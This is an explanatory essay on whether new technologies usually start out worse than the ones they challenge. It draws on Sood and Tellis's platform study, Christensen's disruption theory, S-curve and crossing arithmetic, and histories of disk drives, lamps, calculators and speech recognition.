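# Do New Technologies Usually Start Out Worse Than the Ones They Challenge?

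## What it means for a technology to enter below the one it challenges

Technologies that meet the same need tend to succeed one another. Electric lamps have produced light by heating a wire, passing current through a gas and exciting a semiconductor. Computers have stored data on punched cards, magnetic disks and memory chips. Scholars of innovation have looked for patterns in these successions. One that is now common in business teaching and everyday talk is that a new technology starts out performing worse than the established one, then improves, overtakes it once and stays ahead.

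Whether new technologies usually start out worse matters because managers act on first impressions. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) gives the example of companies that made monitors with cathode-ray tubes, the bulky glass screens of older computers. They discounted how much the resolution of liquid-crystal displays might improve, and Samsung later took the lead in the market with the newer screens. Early poor performance is weak evidence against a new technology if most begin behind, but managers who watch only for inferior rivals will miss much of the competition if many begin ahead.

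Some writers on artificial intelligence expect the AI market to fill with cheap, narrow services, each built or tuned for one bounded kind of task. These would compete with general agents, which take on many kinds of task and choose their own steps. The engineer K. Eric Drexler has proposed that developers build advanced AI as a collection of narrow services. Some writers also assume that the narrow services will start out worse than general agents and catch up later. They base this on the history of other industries, so the assumption is only as sound as the claim that newcomers in those industries usually started out worse.

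### Three claims in one

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, gave the idea one of its best-known forms in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) summarises his view that technologies generally improve along an S-curve, in which early gains are hard, later ones are easier, and progress then levels off. In his account, one technology follows another, each on its own curve, and established firms fail when they miss the switch to a technology that is passing theirs.

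Sood and Tellis sorted earlier work by whether it described new technologies as starting out worse or better than the ones they challenge. They put Foster's S-curves and James Utterback's 1994 work on radical innovation in the first group. In the second they put the "technological discontinuities" that Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson described in 1986, which outperform the technologies they replace from the start. Researchers have disagreed about the starting point, though the view that new technologies start out worse is much better known.

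Adner and Levinthal (2002), in *The Emergence of Emerging Technologies*, argue that radical change typically comes from applying an existing line of technology to a new field of use, and seldom from a leap in the technology itself. Their examples are wireless communication and the internet. Because such a technology was developed for other users, it may not match the established product on the measure its new users care about. But it has also had years to improve in its earlier uses and could arrive ahead, so their argument allows for a weak start without requiring one.

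The popular version of the pattern claims that a new technology starts lower than the old one, that its performance crosses the old technology's exactly once, and that it finishes higher. One of these claims can hold while another fails. A newcomer can start lower and never catch up, as happens to technologies that never leave a small niche. It can also start higher and stay there, finishing higher without any crossing. If it starts lower and finishes higher, the two paths must have crossed an odd number of times, but that could be three times instead of once.

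Lamps show why the distinction matters. Sood and Tellis found that gas-discharge lamps, which make light by passing current through a low-pressure gas, outperformed the best lamps on sale when they were introduced. They later fell behind arc-discharge lamps, and after almost twenty years a large improvement put them back in front. That history contradicts the claims that new technologies start out worse and that they overtake their rivals only once. Whether it also contradicts the claim that they finish ahead depends on the year the record stops, since neither kind of lamp had reached the end of its development. So even strong evidence that new technologies tend to win in the long run doesn't show whether they started out worse.

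### The terms, with lamps as the example

Sood and Tellis define each term by features of the technology so that measurement can settle such questions. They avoid words such as "revolutionary" that presuppose the outcome.

Their basic unit is the *platform technology*, a way of meeting a need that rests on its own scientific principle. Incandescence, in which a current heats a thin wire until it glows, is one platform for lighting, and the light-emitting diode (LED) is another. Firms make two kinds of smaller change within a platform. A *component innovation* changes parts or materials, as when lamp makers switched to tungsten filaments. A *design innovation* changes the layout or the links between parts, as when firms redesigned the large fluorescent lamp as a compact bulb that works on the same principle. Both improve a platform's performance over the years without creating a new platform.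 In these terms, the question of whether new technologies start out worse is only about platforms.

The *primary dimension* for comparing platforms is the aspect of performance that matters most to mainstream buyers. For lamps, Sood and Tellis use efficacy, the light produced per unit of electrical power, in lumens per watt. They use bits per second for data transfer and pixels per square inch for monitors. Every other attribute is a *secondary dimension*. In lighting, these include cleanliness and safety, brightness, working life, size and modularity.

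Whether a new technology is worse than its rivals depends on the measure, and choosing a measure requires a judgement about what buyers want. Sood and Tellis report that a new technology almost always introduces a new dimension of performance, as liquid-crystal screens did with compactness and plasma screens did with size. Nearly every new technology is therefore better than its rivals at something. A warehouse owner who pays for power by the megawatt-hour would rank the same lamps differently from a designer who wants a light source that fits inside a wristwatch.

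The *dominant technology* is the one with the best performance on the primary dimension when a new one enters. Sood and Tellis use a separate term, the highest-share technology, for the best seller. The two differed in lighting, where incandescent bulbs led the market for decades after other lamps had passed them in efficacy. A new lamp that beat the ordinary household bulb but trailed the best discharge lamp would therefore count as entering below, although most households would have found it an improvement on what they owned. The comparison uses only the best product on each platform.

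*Entry* means the first commercial sale of a product that uses the technology. Laboratory discoveries, which often come years or even decades earlier, and prototypes that firms announce but never sell do not count. Universal Display Corporation, for example, led the early research on organic LED displays with partners that included Sony and Samsung, but this rule credits entry to the firm that first sold a product. Because engineers have time to fix the worst faults between demonstration and sale, a count that starts at first sale should find fewer inferior newcomers than one that starts in the laboratory. The date of sale is the sensible choice for a buyer or a competitor, but a count based on it does not address the earlier stage, when a research manager has to decide whether to keep funding a weak prototype.

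A technology *enters below* if it performs worse than the dominant technology on the primary dimension at entry, and *enters above* if it performs better. Sood and Tellis call these a "lower attack" and an "upper attack". Of their five lighting platforms, arc-discharge and gas-discharge lamps entered above, while LEDs and lamps that use microwaves to excite a gas entered below. They also list incandescence as entering below, which is odd because it is the earliest platform in their lighting series and they do not name the rival it fell short of. The first technology in a market has no rival to enter below unless one counts whatever people used before, which for lamps would be outside the five platforms.

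A *crossing* is the moment when one technology's performance passes another's on the primary dimension. Sood and Tellis call this "technology disruption" and distinguish it from two events that writers often confuse with it. In "firm disruption", a company selling the new technology gains a larger market share than the biggest company selling the dominant, or best-selling, technology. In "demand disruption", products that use the new technology outsell, in total, products that use the dominant one. Crossings quite often happen without either of the other two events. For example, other lamps passed the incandescent bulb in efficacy long before customers stopped buying it.

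### Disruptive and sustaining

The popular belief that new technologies start out worse goes back largely to Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor whose 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma* grew out of a study of computer disk drives. He calls an innovation *disruptive* if it is worse than existing products on the dimensions that mainstream customers already value but offers something else, such as small size, low price or convenience, that appeals to customers at the edge of the market. A *sustaining* innovation improves performance on the dimensions that mainstream customers already value.

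Sustaining innovations are often small steps within an existing technology, but some are leaps. A platform that enters above the dominant one on the primary dimension is such a leap, and Sood and Tellis match it to the term "sustaining displacing" in Christensen's later work. They match "disruptive" to a platform that enters below the dominant one but is better on a secondary dimension. Gas-discharge lamps would fit the first description, and LEDs would fit the second because they are small and modular.

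Christensen and his co-authors wrote in 2018 that most innovations are sustaining, and called the disruptive kind "the rarer type". Anyone who cites him for the view that new technologies usually start out worse has mistaken his account of one kind of innovation for a claim about all of them. Nor does his statement show that new technologies usually don't start out worse. It covers every innovation, including the small improvements firms make each year to existing products, so it can't be used to estimate how often a technology based on a new scientific principle enters below an old one.

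The two vocabularies also classify technologies differently. Christensen applied "disruptive" to platforms, designs and components alike. Sood and Tellis treat hard disks and floppy disks as products of a single platform, magnetic storage. By that rule, the successive generations of smaller disk drives on which the theory of disruption rests are new designs within one technology and would not count as new platforms. The drive makers' history may therefore be excellent evidence about how firms lose their customers without being evidence about how platforms begin.

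"Disruptive" is also a relative term, and became more so as the theory developed. Christensen and colleagues hold that the internet was disruptive to shops but sustaining to mail-order retailers, who could use it to make money in the way they already did. They write that no innovation is disruptive in itself, because much depends on how a firm chooses to position it. Their example is the transistor, which RCA used in markets that vacuum tubes already served and Sony put into pocket radios for teenagers. Critics have complained that, under this definition, people can recognise a disruptive technology only in hindsight. By contrast, an observer can tell whether a technology enters below another on the day it is first sold, by comparing the two on a single measure.

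Entering below is also a broader category than disruption in Christensen's sense. It includes newcomers that are worse on the primary dimension and no better on any other, whereas Christensen's definition requires some compensating attraction. Christensen described disruptive products as typically cheaper, but the definition of entering below doesn't depend on price, so an inferior technology can enter below even if it is expensive.

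### What "usually" requires

The claim that new technologies usually enter below the ones they challenge means that, in some defined set of new technologies, clearly more than half did. Examples cannot establish this. A supporter of the claim has to define the set by a rule that does not depend on how the technologies began or how they fared, and then check every one.

Lists of famous cases break that rule unintentionally. Sood and Tellis remark that an entrant with a crude product that brings down a giant makes a good story. Good stories get into textbooks, but a technology that was better from the start and won surprises nobody, so the lists are likely to leave it out. This makes inferior starts look too common. The lists are also likely to miss technologies that started out worse and vanished, since these leave few records, and that omission makes inferior starts look too rare and too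 successful. Peter Cohan suggested in 2000 that findings about disruptive technologies might hold less well in a random sample, and Erwin Danneels called in 2004 for research on a comprehensive list.

Sood and Tellis tried to meet the requirement by including every platform technology ever commercialised in each of seven markets, among them lighting, computer memory and painkillers. This gave them 36 technologies, including some that never got beyond a niche, and 47 per cent of them entered below. The set is complete within each market, but Sood and Tellis chose the markets. They wanted at least two technologies in each, a mix of young and old markets, and some overlap with earlier research so that they could compare results. These aims are reasonable, but the seven markets are not a random sample of all industries, and the overlap may have brought in markets that interested earlier scholars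 because something dramatic had happened there.

The result also depends on how large a change counts as a new technology. Sood and Tellis counted 36 platforms and left out design and component innovations, which ran into the hundreds. Had they included them, most of the cases would have been small changes, such as new filaments and smaller casings. Firms have little reason to sell a new filament that is worse than the old one unless it is cheaper or lasts longer, so a count at that level would probably find few technologies that started out worse.

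## Theory: why a new technology might start worse, and why it might start better

The usual reason to expect a new technology to start out worse is that performance tends to follow an S-curve. In the life-cycle account of the curve, performance rises slowly at first because few researchers work on the technology and they have basic problems to solve. Once makers settle on a standard design, performance climbs quickly because sales fund research and engineers can concentrate on one set of problems. The curve later flattens as the technology approaches a physical limit or grows so complicated that each gain takes more effort than the one before. A young technology that goes on sale while the established one is near the top of its curve will therefore perform worse.

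Some industry histories fit this picture. Utterback and Acee (2002), in *Nano-technology*, quote a 1976 study by Arnold Cooper and Dan Schendel of major innovations and the industries they threatened. The typical innovation was "crude and expensive" at first, spread through one sub-market after another, and passed the old technology in sales within five to fourteen years.

The shape of the curve does not produce a low start on its own, however. The most common formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

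P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here P is performance in year t, L is the ceiling, m is the year in which performance reaches half the ceiling, and k determines how steeply the curve rises. Suppose the old technology has levelled off at 100 and the new one has a ceiling of 1,000. At 1 per cent of its ceiling the new technology scores 10, far below the old one. At 12 per cent it scores 120 and is already better, though it is still early on its own curve. If k is 0.3, it needs just under nine years to get from 10 to 120. The new technology is worse at launch if a firm starts selling it at the beginning of those nine years, and better if the firm waits until the end. The S-curve therefore implies a low start only if firms start selling early.

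Much of a technology's slow early progress may come before its first sale. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) lists six stages in the life of a disruptive technology. Sales to early adopters come fourth, after the theory, the laboratory prototype and a search for funding in which many projects waver. The report also calls the single S-curve an oversimplification, because most technologies go through a series of such curves. If so, the gap between a newcomer and an old technology would depend partly on when the newcomer enters, since the old technology's performance might have just begun to climb again or might have been flat for years.

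### A firm enters when somebody will buy

A firm can start selling a new technology as soon as some buyers prefer it to anything else they can get for the same money. Those buyers need not be typical, so a technology can go on sale while most buyers still consider it inferior.

Suppose an old and a new technology sell at the same price and buyers care about two things. The old technology scores 100 on the primary dimension and 20 on a secondary one, such as compactness. The new one scores 60 and 80. Each buyer values a product at a weighted average of its two scores. Mainstream buyers put a weight of 0.9 on the primary dimension and 0.1 on the secondary one. To them the old technology is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92 and the new one 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 80 = 62, so they keep buying the old one. Other buyers, perhaps people who need something portable, use weights of 0.3 and 0.7. They value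 the old technology at 44 and the new one at 74, so they buy the new one. The new technology can therefore sell even though its primary score is 40 per cent lower than its rival's.

A buyer whose weight on the primary dimension is 0.6 values the two products equally. The firm's market at entry is everyone with a lower weight, and it may be tiny. If the product needs an expensive factory, the firm could decide that so few customers would never pay for it, and wait until the technology is better. Two firms with identical prototypes might therefore enter years apart, at different levels of performance, because one needs a bigger market than the other.

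Mainstream buyers in this example would switch before the new technology caught up on the primary measure. If the old technology does not improve and the new one keeps its secondary score of 80, they switch once the new one's primary score passes 93.3, because the little weight they put on compactness makes up for the remaining gap. In lighting, however, households gave up the incandescent bulb long after the new technology had overtaken it. The same arithmetic gives a late switch when the new product costs more than the old one or is worse on a secondary dimension.

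A weighted sum breaks down at the extremes. It implies that niche buyers would value a new product with a primary score of zero at 56, more than the 44 they give the old one, even if the product were a lamp that gave no light. Real buyers require some minimum level of primary performance, whatever else a product offers, and this limits how far below the old technology a new one can start.

The minimum quality buyers will accept is probably lowest among people who don't already own a similar product. Utterback and Acee cite advice from Christensen and two co-authors that companies should look for people who find existing products too expensive or too complicated to use. These people would otherwise go without, so a product can be much worse than the best one on sale and still be the best they can get.

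### Without a niche, a technology waits

Without its secondary advantage, the new technology would score 60 and 20. It would then be worse than the old one on the primary dimension, no better on the secondary one and no cheaper, so no buyer would prefer it, whatever weights they gave the two dimensions. Unless its developers could lower the price or add some other attraction, they would have to raise its primary score above 100 to sell it. If it reached the market at all, it would therefore start out better than the old technology on the primary dimension.

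Drawbacks further raise the primary score a newcomer needs. If it scores only 10 on the secondary dimension and costs enough extra that buyers take 20 points off its value, mainstream buyers will switch only if its primary score is above 123. A newcomer that is heavy, awkward or expensive has to be much better at the main job to sell at all, so some technologies should enter the market with a primary score well above that of the technology they challenge.

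Sood and Tellis found that all but a few new technologies had some other attraction, so in principle most could have entered the market performing worse than the old technology if their makers had found the right buyers. Yet fewer than half of the 36 technologies did so. In many other cases, the new attraction may have been too slight to sell an inferior product, or the developers may already have overtaken the old technology by the time they had something to sell.

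Developers can make a new technology better than the old one before it reaches the market only if it can improve while nobody is buying it. An old idea in economics makes that doubtful. Since Theodore Wright's work in 1936, researchers have linked falling unit costs to cumulative production, on the view that makers learn by making. If production were the only source of improvement, developers would have to sell a poor version before they could make a good one, and new technologies would almost always start out worse.

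Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies whose costs and performance improved significantly during periods without commercial production. They attribute the gains to deliberate research and development, in which researchers created new materials, changed production processes and made device features smaller. Because all 13 technologies improved, the study can't show how often an unsold technology stalls. Improvement in the laboratory also doesn't mean that a technology will be ahead of its rival when it goes on sale. But the study is good evidence that a technology doesn't have to pass through a stage of weak commercial products.

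Someone still has to pay for years of work without revenue, and the National Research Council's committee saw many projects waver at the funding stage. A technology that moves in from another field, as Adner and Levinthal describe, avoids this problem because its earlier customers have paid for the improvement.

### Price, and entry from above

At equal prices, a technology that performs better on the primary measure and has no drawbacks should attract nearly all buyers at once. But such technologies often cost more at first, and then only some buyers want them. Utterback and Acee therefore include price in the comparison. They later published their argument in a journal as *Disruptive Technologies* (2005).

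"Disruptive Technologies: An Expanded View" argues that Christensen wrote only about "attack from below" and ignored other patterns that may matter as much or more. It cites Utterback's 1994 book in support, although Sood and Tellis read the same book as an account of inferior starts.

Utterback and Acee compare each new technology with the one it challenges on cost, "traditional" performance and "added" performance. The last two correspond closely to the primary and secondary dimensions. The new technology can be lower or higher on each of the three, which makes eight combinations, and they give an example of each.

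| Cost | Primary performance | Secondary performance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | Higher | Hard disk drives, as Christensen described them |
| Lower | Higher | Higher | Compact disc against vinyl record |
| Lower | Lower | Lower | Wafer board against plywood |
| Lower | Higher | Lower | Oriented strand board against plywood |
| Higher | Lower | Higher | Digital camera against film camera |
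| Higher | Higher | Higher | Fuel injection against carburettor |
| Higher | Lower | Lower | Wartime substitutes |
| Higher | Higher | Lower | Electronic calculator against slide rule |

Half the rows describe entry below and half describe entry above, but the table lists every combination, so this split doesn't measure how often each happens. The table shows that Christensen's pattern is one possibility among several, and that most of the others have occurred in ordinary markets. The exception is a technology that costs more and is worse in every respect, which no buyer with a choice would pick. Utterback and Acee's example is petrol made from coal in countries that war or sanctions had cut off from oil.

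A worse product can win buyers on price alone. Wafer board, a construction panel made from wood chips, was cheaper than plywood and worse in every other way, yet it took a small part of plywood's market. Oriented strand board, a better panel of the same general kind, then replaced wafer board completely and reached a market share about equal to plywood's. This is a case of a technology starting out worse and catching up only if the two panels count as one technology. Otherwise, wafer board started out worse than plywood and stayed worse, while oriented strand board started out better.

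Electronic calculators are the clearest case of entry from above. Early models cost much more than slide rules, weighed more, were more complicated, needed electrical power and gave off heat. But they were so much better at calculating that scientists bought them anyway, and slide-rule makers soon went out of business. Simpler, cheaper and more portable models later reached the mass market. Fuel injection began in luxury and sports cars, then spread to other cars. The ballpoint pen, which Cooper and Schendel studied, originally cost more than a fountain pen, and the cheap disposable version came later.

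New technologies move down the market this way because buyers differ in how much they will pay for better performance. Suppose the old technology still scores 100 and 20, and the new one scores 200 and 20 but costs $90 more. Buyers with mainstream weights value the old technology at 92 points and the new one at 182, a difference of 90 points. At first only people who would pay more than a dollar a point buy the new one, and they are likely to be professionals or the rich. If the price difference falls to $9, anyone who would pay more than ten cents a point switches. The new technology was ahead on the primary dimension from the first day and its performance never changed, but an observer who looked only at sales might think it had started out worse because it spread slowly.

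Utterback and Acee's table puts Christensen's hard disk drives in the low-cost row, which is questionable because their text describes the smaller drives as slower and more expensive at first. The two descriptions could be compatible if a small drive cost less to buy but more per unit of storage, though Utterback and Acee do not draw that distinction. More generally, Sood and Tellis found that technologies that performed worse than older ones at first were not cheaper. Digital cameras also cost more than film cameras and took worse pictures, but buyers could edit, store and send the images. Christensen and his co-authors thought that camera makers had made a mistake and would have reached more new users with a simpler product.

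### How long a newcomer takes to catch up

When a technology enters below, the size of the gap matters less than it first appears, because the rates of improvement count for so much. Suppose both technologies improve at constant rates. Let P_old and P_new be their performance at entry, and g_old and g_new their log growth rates, meaning the natural logarithm of one plus the yearly gain. After t years the old technology performs at P_old × e^(g_old × t) and the new one at P_new × e^(g_new × t). The crossing comes when the two are equal. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives:

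t = ln(P_old / P_new) / (g_new − g_old)

If the new technology improves by 40 per cent a year and the old one by 15 per cent, their logarithmic growth rates are about 0.336 and 0.140, a difference of 0.197. A newcomer that starts at one tenth of the old technology's performance then needs about 11.7 years to catch up, and one that starts at half needs about 3.5. The lower starting point adds only about eight years. If the old technology improved by 25 per cent a year instead, the newcomer that starts at one tenth would need about 20 years.

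The formula also gives how long a technology with no niche must wait before going on sale. Two new technologies might each start at one tenth of the old one's performance and improve at 40 per cent a year. One has a compact form that some buyers want, so it goes on sale at once and enters below. The other offers buyers only its primary performance, so its developers keep it in the laboratory for at least 11.7 years and it enters above. A researcher who counts technologies by their standing at first sale would put these two in opposite categories, even though their performance follows the same path. The count therefore depends on what early buyers want as well as on how good the new technology is.

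An S-curve starts slowly in absolute terms, but its early growth is close to a constant percentage. On a logistic curve the percentage gain is largest at the beginning and shrinks as performance nears the ceiling. The technology with a ceiling of 1,000 and k of 0.3 goes from 10 to about 13 in one year, a gain of roughly a third. Much later it goes from 500 to 574, a gain of 15 per cent. A manager who looks only at the three extra points may think the technology is barely improving. A forecaster who assumes that the early percentage gains will last can make the opposite mistake and predict that the technology will overtake its rival sooner than it does, or when it never will.

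### Why the simplest models allow only one crossing

If both technologies improve at constant percentage rates, the logarithm of the ratio of their performances changes by the same amount every year, so the lead can change at most once. A newcomer that starts behind eventually overtakes the old technology if it improves faster, and otherwise never catches up. A newcomer that starts ahead keeps its lead if it improves at least as fast as the old technology, and otherwise loses it permanently. Under constant rates, gas-discharge lamps could not have lost the lead to arc-discharge lamps and then regained it.

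Two logistic S-curves can cross at most twice. If the newcomer starts below and has the higher ceiling, they cross exactly once, because the number of crossings must be odd. The popular picture of a newcomer that starts worse and then overtakes for good therefore depends on its higher ceiling as well as its low start. A newcomer with a lower ceiling might pass the old technology during its fast climb and then fall behind again, or never pass it. More than two crossings require growth that speeds up again after slowing, for instance because engineers find a better material.

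Chance can also produce extra crossings. In *How predictable is technological progress*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied historical costs for 53 technologies and modelled each year's change in the logarithm of cost as a constant trend plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so forecasts become less certain the further ahead they reach. Farmer and Lafond used cost because the data were available and comparable across technologies, but the same reasoning about crossings applies to falling costs as to rising performance.

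Farmer and Lafond use solar modules as their example. The cost of modules had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980, to $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. They compare modules with a hypothetical rival that cost a third as much in 2013 and, like coal, had no long-term trend in cost. The crossing formula gives ln 3 / 0.10, or about 11 years, for the modules to catch up. With random shocks, the modules have an even chance of being cheaper at that point. Larger shocks leave the date unchanged but make an earlier or later crossing more likely.

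The uncertainty was considerable even for a technology with such a steady record. The trend implied a module price of about 15 cents per watt in 2030, but Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that the price would be no lower than in 2013. In their tests on past data, progress at longer horizons also tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

If the model includes random shocks, the gap between two technologies fluctuates around its trend. Near the expected crossing date, the two are almost level, so a few good or bad years can switch the lead back and forth even if neither trend has changed. Several crossings close together are therefore weak evidence that the rates of improvement have shifted. A lead that lasts for years and then reverses, as happened with the lamps, is much harder to attribute to chance.

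## Histories of single industries

The most influential evidence that new technologies start out worse comes from hard disk drives. In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) collected the specifications of every drive model that any company introduced between 1975 and 1994 to compare new and old designs from the same year. His best-known comparison uses data from 1981, when 5.25-inch drives had been on sale for less than a year and 8-inch drives were the standard choice for makers of minicomputers, the mid-sized business machines of the time.

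| Attribute | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive | The newcomer was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes | Worse |
| Access time | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds | Worse |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 | Worse |
| Price of one drive | $3,000 | $2,000 | Better |
| Volume | 566 cubic inches | 150 cubic inches | Better |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds | Better |

The smaller drive was worse on all the measures that mattered to minicomputer makers. It held a sixth as much, took more than five times as long to access data, and cost four times as much per megabyte. But its size, weight and unit price appealed to the firms that were starting to build desktop personal computers. Each drive cost a third less even though each megabyte cost more, so Utterback and Acee's descriptions of the smaller drives as cheaper and as more expensive are consistent.

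The 5.25-inch drive was smaller than the 8-inch drive but held less data for its size. Christensen's figures work out to about 0.07 megabytes per cubic inch for the 5.25-inch drive and 0.11 for the 8-inch, so a customer with a lot of data would have needed more room for small drives than for large ones. The small drive was attractive because it fitted into a desktop computer and the computer's maker could afford it.

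The gap was probably wider when the 5.25-inch drive first went on sale. Seagate introduced its first model in 1980 with a capacity of 5 megabytes, according to the Computer History Museum's *1980*. Shortly before, the 8-inch drive had also started out worse than the drives it challenged. The museum's *1979* describes the first models, which held 10 to 40 megabytes and cost more per megabyte than the older 14-inch drives. A typical mainframe had come with about 130 megabytes of disk capacity as early as 1974. Minicomputer users bought the 8-inch drives anyway because they were small and used little power.

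It is less clear that the smaller drives ever overtook the larger ones. An 8-inch disk has about 2.3 times the area of a 5.25-inch disk, so with the same recording density and number of disks, the larger drive holds more. The smaller drives' slow access time probably came from cheap parts rather than their size, since the arm on a small disk has less distance to travel.

Small drives could win customers from larger ones without overtaking them in capacity. Christensen and colleagues explain that technology often improves faster than customers' needs grow. By Christensen's figures, the disk capacity of a typical mainframe rose by 15 per cent a year after 1974, while recording density rose by about 35 per cent a year. A small drive could therefore reach the capacity a customer needed while larger drives on sale at the same time still held several times more. Disk drives are strong evidence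 that new technologies start out worse, but much weaker evidence that they later overtake the old ones.

### Better parts for the same drives

The small drives were exceptions in the disk drive industry. Christensen examined each new technology that drive makers introduced and concluded that most improved the performance existing customers already valued. He names four reductions in disk size as the most important disruptive changes: from 14 inches to 8, 8 to 5.25, 5.25 to 3.5, and later 2.5 to 1.8. In the same chapter he names about ten sustaining changes, including new recording codes, faster motors, new materials for disks and heads, and even one change of size, the 2.5-inch drive.

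Read-write heads, the tiny electromagnets that write data on a disk's surface and read it back, are the best-documented example. Makers had long ground their heads from ferrite, a magnetic ceramic. By refining these heads and the oxide coating on the disks, they raised recording density from 1 megabit per square inch in 1976 to 20 in 1989. They made the newer thin-film heads by depositing a film of metal and etching a much finer electromagnet into it, using methods from chip-making. Both kinds of head do the same job for the same customers, so density is a fair measure of both.

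According to an internal IBM report from 1989–90 on competitors' storage products, Hitachi's ferrite heads had reached 9 and 14 megabits per square inch in two products, and its thin-film heads had reached 34.5. Some of the jump may have come from other changes that Hitachi made between products. Hitachi also wasn't the first to use thin-film heads, since Burroughs had put them in drives in 1976 and IBM in 1979. The figures therefore show that thin-film heads were far better by the time Hitachi adopted them, but not that they were better when they first went on sale. Christensen's graph doesn't show whether they were either, because it averages the density of all the drives that used each kind of head. Answering that would require comparing the best drive of each kind in the year thin-film heads were first sold.

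Still, the way firms developed thin-film heads suggests that the heads were better than ferrite ones when they entered the market. A thin-film head offers a buyer little except better recording, so, like any technology without a niche, it could not sell until it outperformed ferrite. Makers foresaw the limits of ferrite as early as 1965, but none sold an alternative until 1976. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million on the new heads. The pioneers of thin-film disks each spent more than eight years and $50 million, although the chip industry had already developed the coatings to a high standard.

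Established drive makers led every one of these sustaining changes, and the better components did not bring down the leading firms. About sixty firms entered the industry between 1982 and 1986. Only four of them put thin-film heads in their first products, and all four failed commercially. Christensen had already concluded in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992) that new firms had an advantage when a drive's architecture (how its parts fit together) changed, but not when the parts themselves changed.

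### Speech recognition

Automatic speech recognition, which turns spoken words into text, has a longer commercial record. *Dynamic Commercialization Strategies for Disruptive Technologies* (Marx, Gans and Hsu, 2013) follows the firms that entered the industry between 1952 and 2010. Its main source is about 15,000 pages of trade journals, which begin in 1981, but few firms were active before then. The sample has 579 firms, excluding publicly traded companies and consultancies.

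Marx and colleagues studied how firms sell a technology that starts out worse than its rivals, using three speech recognition techniques that seemed to fit. Software-only systems, introduced in 1990, ran without special signal-processing hardware, which made them cheaper and more convenient but limited their vocabulary. Word-spotting systems, from 1992, detected a few key words such as "operator" and ignored the rest of what the caller said. Grammar-free systems, from 2001, did not restrict users to a fixed list of phrases, at the risk of more mistakes.

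To show that these techniques really did lag, Marx and colleagues used vocabulary size, the number of words or phrases a system can recognise, which they found for 455 firms at the time of entry. Accuracy was the more obvious measure, but sellers' claims had made it useless. In September 1981 one company claimed 85 per cent accuracy. Within five months another claimed 99 per cent, and many others soon claimed the same.

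A firm counted as an early adopter if it took up one of the techniques within three years of its introduction, and 118 firms did. These firms had entered the industry with an average vocabulary of 6,761 words, compared with 15,673 for the others. Early adopters' vocabularies were still about half as large after adjustment for year of entry, patents, venture funding and other differences between firms.

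This is reasonable evidence that the firms started behind, but it is weaker evidence about the technologies:

- The comparison pools all three techniques, so one of them could have matched its rivals.
- The vocabulary figure dates from the firm's entry into the industry. If a firm entered in 1985 and adopted word-spotting in 1993, its figure describes a product older than the technique.
- A small vocabulary is also no defect in a word-spotting system. A telephone company that only wants to route collect calls loses nothing if the system can't take dictation.

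It is harder to tell whether the techniques caught up. Marx and colleagues could trace vocabulary over time for only a handful of firms, so they compared annual sales per employee instead. Early adopters started lower than other firms and later passed them. But the comparison covers only the 291 firms that lasted more than two years, and sales per employee don't measure how well a system recognises speech.

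The effect on established firms differed from that in the disk drive industry. Established firms had little reason to license a technique that worked worse than their own, so early adopters more often sold products themselves. Once they had shown the technique's value, some switched to licensing it or sold their company to a larger one. Fifteen of the 118 early adopters (12.7 per cent) made that switch, compared with 36 of the other 461 firms (7.8 per cent). The numbers are small, and Marx and colleagues caution that the link may not be causal.

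### Newcomers that started ahead

Some new technologies in speech recognition also started out better than the ones they challenged. Hidden Markov models, a statistical method that spread after 1983, allowed larger vocabularies than earlier systems, and Marx and colleagues class them as sustaining.

Electronic calculators were more precise than slide rules from the start. A user can read an ordinary slide rule to about three significant figures, while early electronic calculators typically showed eight digits or more. The calculators could also add and subtract, which an ordinary slide rule cannot do.

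Fuel injection is harder to score because car buyers might put power, fuel consumption or reliability first. Utterback and Acee rate it above the carburettor on traditional performance, but it might not rate higher on a measure such as repair costs. The sports-car owners who were among its first buyers presumably cared more about power than most drivers did.

A new technology can also be better than its rival and still struggle to convince buyers. Qualcomm's CDMA technology for mobile phones let many calls share one frequency at once, while the rival TDMA method gave them separate time slots. CDMA was expected to use the airwaves more efficiently, but a Stanford professor said it would "violate the laws of physics" and accused Qualcomm of faking its first demonstration. Qualcomm put licensing aside and made its own base stations and handsets to prove that the method worked. Andrew Viterbi,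 who as a co-founder of Qualcomm was not a neutral source, told Marx and colleagues that persuading the phone companies took three or four years. Buyers' doubts can delay a superior technology as much as a high price can.

Some business teachers present starting with high-end customers as an ordinary way to enter a market. *Case Article—Seagate–Quantum*, a teaching case, contrasts small disk drives, which spread upwards from the low end of the market, with the Pentium IV processor, which sold first to high-end customers. Like the new disk drive heads, the Pentium IV was an improvement within an existing platform. The calculator is a better example of a new platform, because it works on a different principle from the slide rule.

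### Why cases cannot give a rate

Histories like these can explain how a worse product finds buyers, which a table of starting positions can't do. They can also correct claims about what always happens. According to Christensen and colleagues, the early theory was based on the assumption that disruptive products begin in the lowest tier of an existing market. Researchers then found products whose first buyers had owned nothing similar, such as the early personal computer and the chotuKool, a battery-powered portable refrigerator. A few such cases were enough for them to add a second category for these products.

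The same cases can't show how often new technologies start out worse, because of how researchers find them. Christensen began by asking why well-run leading firms lose their position. Suppose that 100 new technologies each enter a different market, and half start out worse than the dominant technology and half better. Leading firms fall in 20 of the markets where the newcomer started out worse, but in only 5 of those where it started out better, because they are quick to adopt a superior technology, as the drive makers were. A researcher who starts from the 25 markets with fallen leaders will find that the newcomer started out worse in 80 per cent of them, although the share across all 100 markets is 50 per cent.

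Marx and colleagues avoided this problem for firms by including nearly every firm that entered, but not for technologies. They chose three techniques that matched a description and did not list every new technique in the field, so their data can't show what share of techniques started behind. In a post on the blog Digitopoly, Gans writes that they could identify the disruptive techniques "ex post", meaning after seeing how they turned out. His definition requires a technique to start behind and improve quickly, so one that started behind and stayed there would not qualify.

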